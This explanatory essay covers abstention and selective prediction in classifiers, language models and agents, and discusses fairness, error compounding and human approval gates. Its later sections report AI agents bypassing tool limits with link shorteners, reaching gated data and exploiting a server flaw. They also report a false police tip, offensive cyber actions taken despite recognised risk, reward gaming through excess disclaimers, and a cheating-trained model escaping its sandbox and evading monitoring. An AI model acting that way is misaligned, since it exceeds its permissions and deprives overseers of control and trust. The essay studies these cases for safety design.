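### Errors that fall on one group

Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggested that the expected harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. An overall error rate can't show whether a system meets this limit, and rejection can make the imbalance between groups worse.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on five data sets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In each data set, an unreliable clue usually accompanies the correct answer, and networks learn to rely on it. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy before any rejection, generally the people or things for which the clue points to the wrong answer.

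| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the system rejects more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device, 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments, 448,000 comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
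| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Rejecting more cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, rejecting half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the next-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%. The worst group in CelebA was blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training photographs. The more confident the network was about a photograph of a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong.

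The X-rays show why this matters for harm as well as fairness. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does worst on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the margin. A case's margin is the system's confidence if its answer is right, and minus that confidence if its answer is wrong. A threshold τ removes all cases with margins between −τ and τ. If *F*(*m*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of *m* or less, the group's accuracy among answered cases is

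(1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ)).

Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the majority (95% of the population) and at −0.25 for the minority (5%). Without rejection, the system is right in about 84% of majority cases and 40% of minority cases. With a rejection threshold of 1, it is right in about 96% of the majority cases it answers and 32% of the minority cases it answers. Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 94%, so a test that reported only the total would show a large improvement and miss the minority's decline.

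The minority does worse because the centre of its curve lies among the wrong answers, and raising the threshold removes its right answers faster than its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric curves, rejection steadily lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts below one half and steadily raises it otherwise. Even when the worst group starts above one half, it tends to gain less than other groups. On all five data sets, the worst group did worse than it would have if the system had spread the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group.

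To fix this, they trained the network to minimise its loss on whichever group it served worst. Accuracy before rejection then became similar across groups, and rejection improved it at similar rates for all of them. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and designers often lack that information.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, so abstention can also make fairness possible. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested a change of confidence score on three models that classify photographs by comparing them with written descriptions. They set each threshold so that the model answered about 80% of cases. On Waterbirds, when the score was the lead of the highest output over the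 second, the models answered the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Using the highest output alone shrank the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about two points. On a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. The better score appears to depend on the data, so a designer has to check coverage and error for each group.

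### Rejection as a way to refuse service

A rejection can also harm a person, and selective risk doesn't count that harm. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that an abstention rate gives no information about what happens to the deferred cases. A lender could use this to turn away people it doesn't want by labeling them "uncertain" and sending them through a review so slow or demanding that they give up. Regulators would then see few outright refusals.

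*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) showed that a dishonest company could build this into a model. Its attack, Mirage, trains a network to keep giving the right answer for a chosen group but with low confidence. One experiment on loan data targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted money for home improvements. Training pushed the network's confidence in the right answer for these people towards 60%, although it was right about nearly 94% of them. A 70% confidence threshold would then reject most of the group. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the attack.

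An audit of calibration can detect rejection aimed at a particular group, because answers given with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time, not 94%. Rabanser and colleagues designed a cryptographic proof that lets an auditor check how confidence compares with accuracy without seeing the model. The audit works only if its data include enough people from the targeted group, and poor calibration can have an innocent cause. For large image networks, the proof takes up to about five and a half minutes per image. Outsiders can also exploit rejection. Rabanser and colleagues cite an attack by Lorenz and others in which poisoned training data make a system reject so many inputs that it overloads the people who handle them.

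### More answers and longer tasks

A fixed error rate produces more errors as volume grows. With a selective risk of 1%, a thousand answers contain about 10 mistakes and a billion contain about 10 million. A failure that occurs once in a million answers has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but will occur about 1,000 times in a billion answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. They could forecast whether such behaviours would emerge in up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

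Many tasks also require a long series of correct answers. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that at a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares its chance of success, so 200 steps would all succeed 13% of the time.

The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the share of flawless runs could be anywhere from 0%, if every run contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in 1% of runs and those runs get every step wrong. The average is one error per run in both cases. Clustering raises the share of flawless runs, but it can increase the total harm if ten mistakes in the same run do more than ten times the damage of one.

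Real errors seem to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend to either end well or derail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

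Errors can also coincide across separate systems, which weakens the common safeguard of checking one system with another. Two independent readers that are each wrong on 1% of cases are both wrong on 0.01%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on about 0.5%, fifty times as often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those errors measure how far each forecast was from the outcome, so their correlations can't be used directly in the two-reader calculation, but they suggest that another company's model is far from an independent check.

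### Limiting the loss itself

Defenders of rejection can reply that designers can often limit the loss from an error. A bank could restrict a check-reading machine to accounts whose checks can't exceed $1,000. If a misread check then costs at most $1,000, a selective risk of 1% limits the expected loss to $10 per check read. The limit must not depend on the machine's own reading, because a rule to accept only amounts read as under $1,000 would let through a $9,000 check misread as $900. Even with a cap on each loss, a thousand such errors in one day from the same cause could cost $1 million.

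Knowing the maximum loss also makes it possible to bound the average loss statistically. Conformal risk control, one method for doing this, requires a known maximum, as *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains. Most guarantees for selective classifiers cover only whether answers are right or wrong, but *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends them to losses of different sizes.

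Reversible decisions limit harm if someone corrects the mistake in time. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing permanent failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without correction, compared with about 60% if each step has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error. But someone has to notice the error first. They also had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning to the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

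Separate thresholds can protect individual groups, but they reduce coverage considerably. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single threshold exceeded a 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. With a threshold for each group, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a set of science questions, but their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a harder set, one of those two declined every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly. Small groups are the main difficulty, because each one needs enough answers of its own. To certify a 1% error rate for each of five groups, with 95% confidence in all five at once, a designer needs at least 459 error-free answers from every group, compared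 with 299 for the population as a whole.

To guard against rare, very large losses, designers can limit the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) gives a method for controlling it under the same conditions as ordinary conformal risk control. In the two invented systems, the worst 1% of answers are the mistakes, which cost an average of $1 each in the first system and $1,001 in the second. Only the first system would meet a $10 limit on this average.

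This average is hard to measure because it depends on the events that people observe least often, as *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes. In nine out of ten samples of 10,000 answers, the worst 1% of the second system's answers would also appear to cost $1 each. A method that allowed for losses of up to $1 million would not certify the system from a sample this small. The same method would certify it if the designers believed that no mistake could cost more than $1.

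## Language models and agents that can decline

To bound errors or losses, someone has to decide which answers were wrong. This is easier for a digit, which has ten possible readings and one correct label, than for a language model, which can answer a question in countless ways, many of them partly right. An agent built on a language model adds another difficulty, because each of its actions changes the situation it faces next.

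### What counts as a mistake

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide plausible responses into valid ones and errors, counting a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. Longer answers are therefore more likely to count as errors. If a biography makes 30 independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, it has a 26% chance of counting as an error. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of error would be more natural for such answers. Their definition also leaves out mistakes that depend on what the user meant, as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones.

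Some questions can't be answered as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, but the question doesn't include the dog's weight, so a good response is to ask for it.

Kirichenko and colleagues count many responses as abstention, including "I don't know", a caveat, a note about missing information, or an answer to only part of the question. A sorting machine can count its rejected envelopes, but recognising this kind of abstention takes judgement, so they used a second language model as the judge. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, which is accurate enough to compare models but not to certify a 1% error rate.

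Language models also refuse requests because the answer would be harmful, even when they know it. If a model knows how to make a nerve agent, a confidence threshold would let it answer, and selective risk would count that answer as a success. Kirichenko and colleagues keep such refusals separate from abstention. A single refusal rate that combines the two is a poor measure of errors, since a model could decline 9% of requests on policy grounds and still guess at every question it can't answer.

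### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the answer in that exact wording. Used as a confidence score, this product can understate the model's confidence, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model puts 90% of its probability on the right date and splits it equally between "12 May", "May 12" and "the twelfth of May", each version gets only 30%.

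Sampling several answers and checking whether they mean the same thing avoids this problem. Sampling can expose a random guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, so a score based on agreement would have rejected them. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The correct number is 1, but most of those ten answers could have agreed with each other, so the same score could have accepted a wrong answer.

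One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which these percentages were unreliable or did not carry over well to new kinds of question. They also cite one in which, with the right prompt, larger models gave more accurate probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) adds scores from a second model acting as judge, and combinations of several scores.

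Training can distort all of these confidence signals. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, which teaches it to predict text, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence partly to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. As with digits, a threshold can still be useful if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

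### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because their training and testing reward it. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of these facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appear. So if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model trained to predict that text should give a false answer to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

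A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, could avoid errors entirely, but its coverage would be very low. Later training could in principle move a language model some way toward this behavior.

Most tests discourage declining to answer. They give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions earns about 200 points by guessing and none by declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which declining may still score below an answer containing fabrications. One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, now also runs a multiple-choice version of it with an option to decline.

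Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target *t*, with a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats declining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *k* points, the break-even confidence is *k*/(1 + *k*).

This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *k*. If we scale these losses so that an error loses 1, declining loses *d* = 1/(1 + *k*), and Chow's threshold of 1 − *d* is also *k*/(1 + *k*).

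| Points lost for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Equivalent rejection cost, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) The first row is ordinary grading, which scores an unanswered question the same as a wrong answer, and no post office or bank would have bought a machine designed that way.

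Chow's *d* describes one operation and stays the same for every envelope, whereas the confidence target can change from one question to the next, and the model has to adjust. A tester can check whether the model adjusts by comparing its error rates at different targets, without asking it for a probability. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application.

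A model can also learn to exploit a reward for caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, partly because the model kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Penalising wrong answers prevents this only if the grader treats a heavily hedged guess as a guess.

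### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench tests whether language models decline to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. The unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, lack key details, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or concern events after the model's training.

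The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so Kirichenko and colleagues also checked how often models abstained when they should have answered. This was generally rare. They tested 20 models, and the results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Making a model larger hardly helped. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

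Models trained to reason step by step were worse at abstaining. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. They often invented the missing information. In some cases they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in the final answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on ordinary questions but generally worse at abstaining.

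The same experiments give some support to Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through the stages of training and found that the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If so, part of the problem is what training rewards, and better training could fix that part.

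A carefully written instruction increased abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improved the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version, which has 3,000 private questions. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate" by taking the questions a model did not answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

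In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, and the Gemini models ran at high effort.

These percentages are not selective risk, because they leave out the right answers. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, it gets *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions wrong, and its selective risk is

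*h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)).

If all four models had answered 60% of the questions correctly, for example, their selective risks would have been about 28%, 25%, 7% and 3%.

Real models differ in how much they know, and this can reverse the order. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives both figures for three older models. The last three columns are calculated from those figures, assuming every response was right, wrong or a refusal.

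| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, by far the highest share of the three models, yet the answers it gave were the least reliable. It could answer so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these risks don't apply to everyday use.

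An undated set of later results from Artificial Analysis includes an even clearer case. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can reach that rate only by declining nearly all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The test's combined score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and this model scored 43. It therefore got about 24% of the questions wrong, which means at least a quarter of the answers it gave were mistakes.

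Figures from 2025 and late 2026 are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that it had removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or faulty.

The firm's overall index of model ability gives some credit for declining. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index and the hallucination rate for 5%. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess has at least a 77% chance of being right. The other 85% of the index comes from different tests, several of which use simple pass-or-fail grading.

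### Guarantees for written answers

A developer who wants to set a limit on errors can apply conformal methods to text. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have a model answer the same question several times and decline if the answers don't agree well enough. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. A stricter agreement threshold can never increase this loss, so developers can use conformal risk control to set it.

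The resulting limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all prompts, so the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered prompts, can be much higher when coverage is low.

It is wasteful to withhold a whole biography because one date is doubtful. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those that score at or below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, people first check every claim in the answers to a set of calibration prompts. For each prompt, the method records the highest score given to a false claim, since a cutoff at that level would remove all the false claims. It then picks the cutoff from these scores by rank, as in ordinary conformal prediction. If the allowed error rate is set to 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in the answer to a new prompt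 from the same source is true.

An answer with no claims left also counts as true, so the guarantee reduces detail rather than coverage. Deleting claims can change the meaning of what remains. If the model is sure of a drug's usual dose but less sure that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, the method may keep the dose and delete the warning.

Both guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, which is harder to ensure for a public chatbot than for Buffalo's mail. People ask about new events and change their questions as they learn what the model is good at, and some try to provoke mistakes. In a conversation, the next question also depends on the previous answer.

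Even without any such change, the 90% is an average over prompts. If four prompts in five are easy and never lead to a false claim, the remaining fifth could do so half the time. The guarantee would then be of little use to someone who asks mainly about obscure medical conditions. Salem and colleagues' experiments with separate thresholds for each group, described earlier, show how much fixing this can reduce coverage.

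### When actions create the next input

An agent that edits the wrong file has to work with that file afterwards, whereas LeNet-1 receives the same next image whether or not it rejects the current digit.

Suppose an agent never repairs its mistakes, and makes a wrong move 1% of the time before its first mistake and 20% of the time afterward. A developer who tests it only in situations with no earlier mistake could correctly certify an error rate of around 1%. Over a run of 100 steps, however, the agent would make about eight mistakes on average, not one. The certificate is valid for the tested situations, but the agent leaves them once it makes a mistake. The coding agent cited earlier, whose edits succeeded much less often after a failed edit, may be an example.

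An agent's rejection rule also changes its later inputs. If software blocks an action, the agent receives a message that the action failed and tries something else. A stricter threshold blocks more actions, so the agent more often encounters situations that may have been rare when the developer chose the threshold. Each threshold may therefore require new runs, whereas a digit classifier can be tested at a hundred thresholds on the same stored images.

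A developer can avoid some of this by treating a complete task as one case. If the agent and its stopping rule stay fixed, 299 tasks without a serious failure support an upper limit of 1% on the rate of serious failures per task, with 95% confidence. This limit accounts for any feedback within a task. But a task can take hours, and the limit applies only if future tasks resemble the tested ones and no task affects another. Two agents working on the same program would violate the last condition.

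Stopping can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database and stops after 6,000 because something looks wrong. Customers are now split between two systems, and payments may go to the wrong place. Say a failed move does 100 units of harm, while stopping does 1 unit before the first account has moved and 20 units halfway through. If the agent estimates a 5% chance of failure, continuing has an expected harm of 5 units, so it should stop if the doubt arises at the start and continue if it arises halfway through. The chance of failure is the same in both cases, so a fixed confidence threshold can't produce both decisions.

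Simply allowing agents to stop seems to help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents with an explicit option to quit were substantially safer than agents without one and nearly as helpful. They avoided harm by quitting tasks with ambiguous instructions. An agent can often spot such ambiguity before it has changed anything, when it can still quit without leaving anything to undo. The paper calls quitting a coarse response and suggests that a better agent would ask a clarifying question.

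### Agents that work around a restriction

LeNet-1 could not respond to a rejection, because the rejection rule was a separate step after the network. An agent can keep working on a task after it is blocked. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that when agents can't complete a task, they often look for other ways to do it, sometimes outside the limits of the assignment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several such cases. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed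 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which the agent met no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and on 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A confidence score might not have prevented this, because the mistake was submitting the form, and the model may have been capable of filling it in.

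Agents do not always stop when they recognise danger. After some cybersecurity exercises had reached real computer systems, Anthropic edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the systems were not simulated. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. AbstentionBench reports a similar gap between expressed doubt and behaviour. Its models reasoned that a question lacked information and then answered it. In some of the original cybersecurity incidents, however, models did try to stop.

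Training may contribute in a similar way. Some reinforcement learning tasks are impossible to complete without cheating, so an agent that cheats earns the reward, while one that honestly reports failure earns nothing. Anthropic found that faulty training tasks, including these, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. In a spring 2026 review, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various problems.

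To test the connection, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding an agent for completing tasks by any means can make it less likely to stop, though Anthropic does not think such rewards are the only cause.

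### Asking before an irreversible step

Requiring a person's approval can still prevent much of the harm, because the system doesn't need a confidence score to know when to ask for it. Software between the agent and its tools can hold every payment, deletion, outgoing message or form submission until someone approves it. It would have held the tip to the Philadelphia police however confident the model was.

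Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps the reviewer's work manageable. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks of 50 actions each, and two actions in each task are irreversible. At one minute per action, a reviewer would need 833 hours to check every action but only 33 to check the irreversible ones. If 1% of those 2,000 irreversible actions are harmful and the reviewer catches four in five of the harmful ones, four get through instead of 20.

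This protection also depends less on the agent's inputs staying the same. If the agent starts proposing ten times as many harmful actions, more will get through, but one request in ten will now be harmful and the reviewer is likely to notice. With an automatic threshold, an agent that is confidently wrong might not trigger any alarm.

People approve requests out of habit, particularly when nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Choosing which actions to send to a person based on their likely consequences can help, but it nearly doubled the number sent in the CASEL simulation described earlier.

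The list of actions that need approval can also be incomplete. For example, link shorteners let Claude use its seemingly harmless web-fetching tool in ways that the tool's limits were meant to prevent. A designer therefore can't rely only on the names of actions, and should also restrict which systems, accounts and data the agent can reach. These restrictions have to be enforced outside the model, where the agent can't reinterpret them.

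Anthropic has added an automatic check of this kind to its high-risk evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, or for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is also a learned system with an error rate, and it may miss some of the same problems the agent misses. But its job is narrower than the agent's, and it doesn't have to complete the task.

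The timing of the request also matters. If the agent moving customer accounts asks for approval before it starts, a refusal wastes a minute of someone's time. If it asks after moving 6,000 accounts, a refusal leaves the customers split between two systems. The reviewer should therefore see the whole sequence of hard-to-reverse steps in advance, along with a tested way to undo them.
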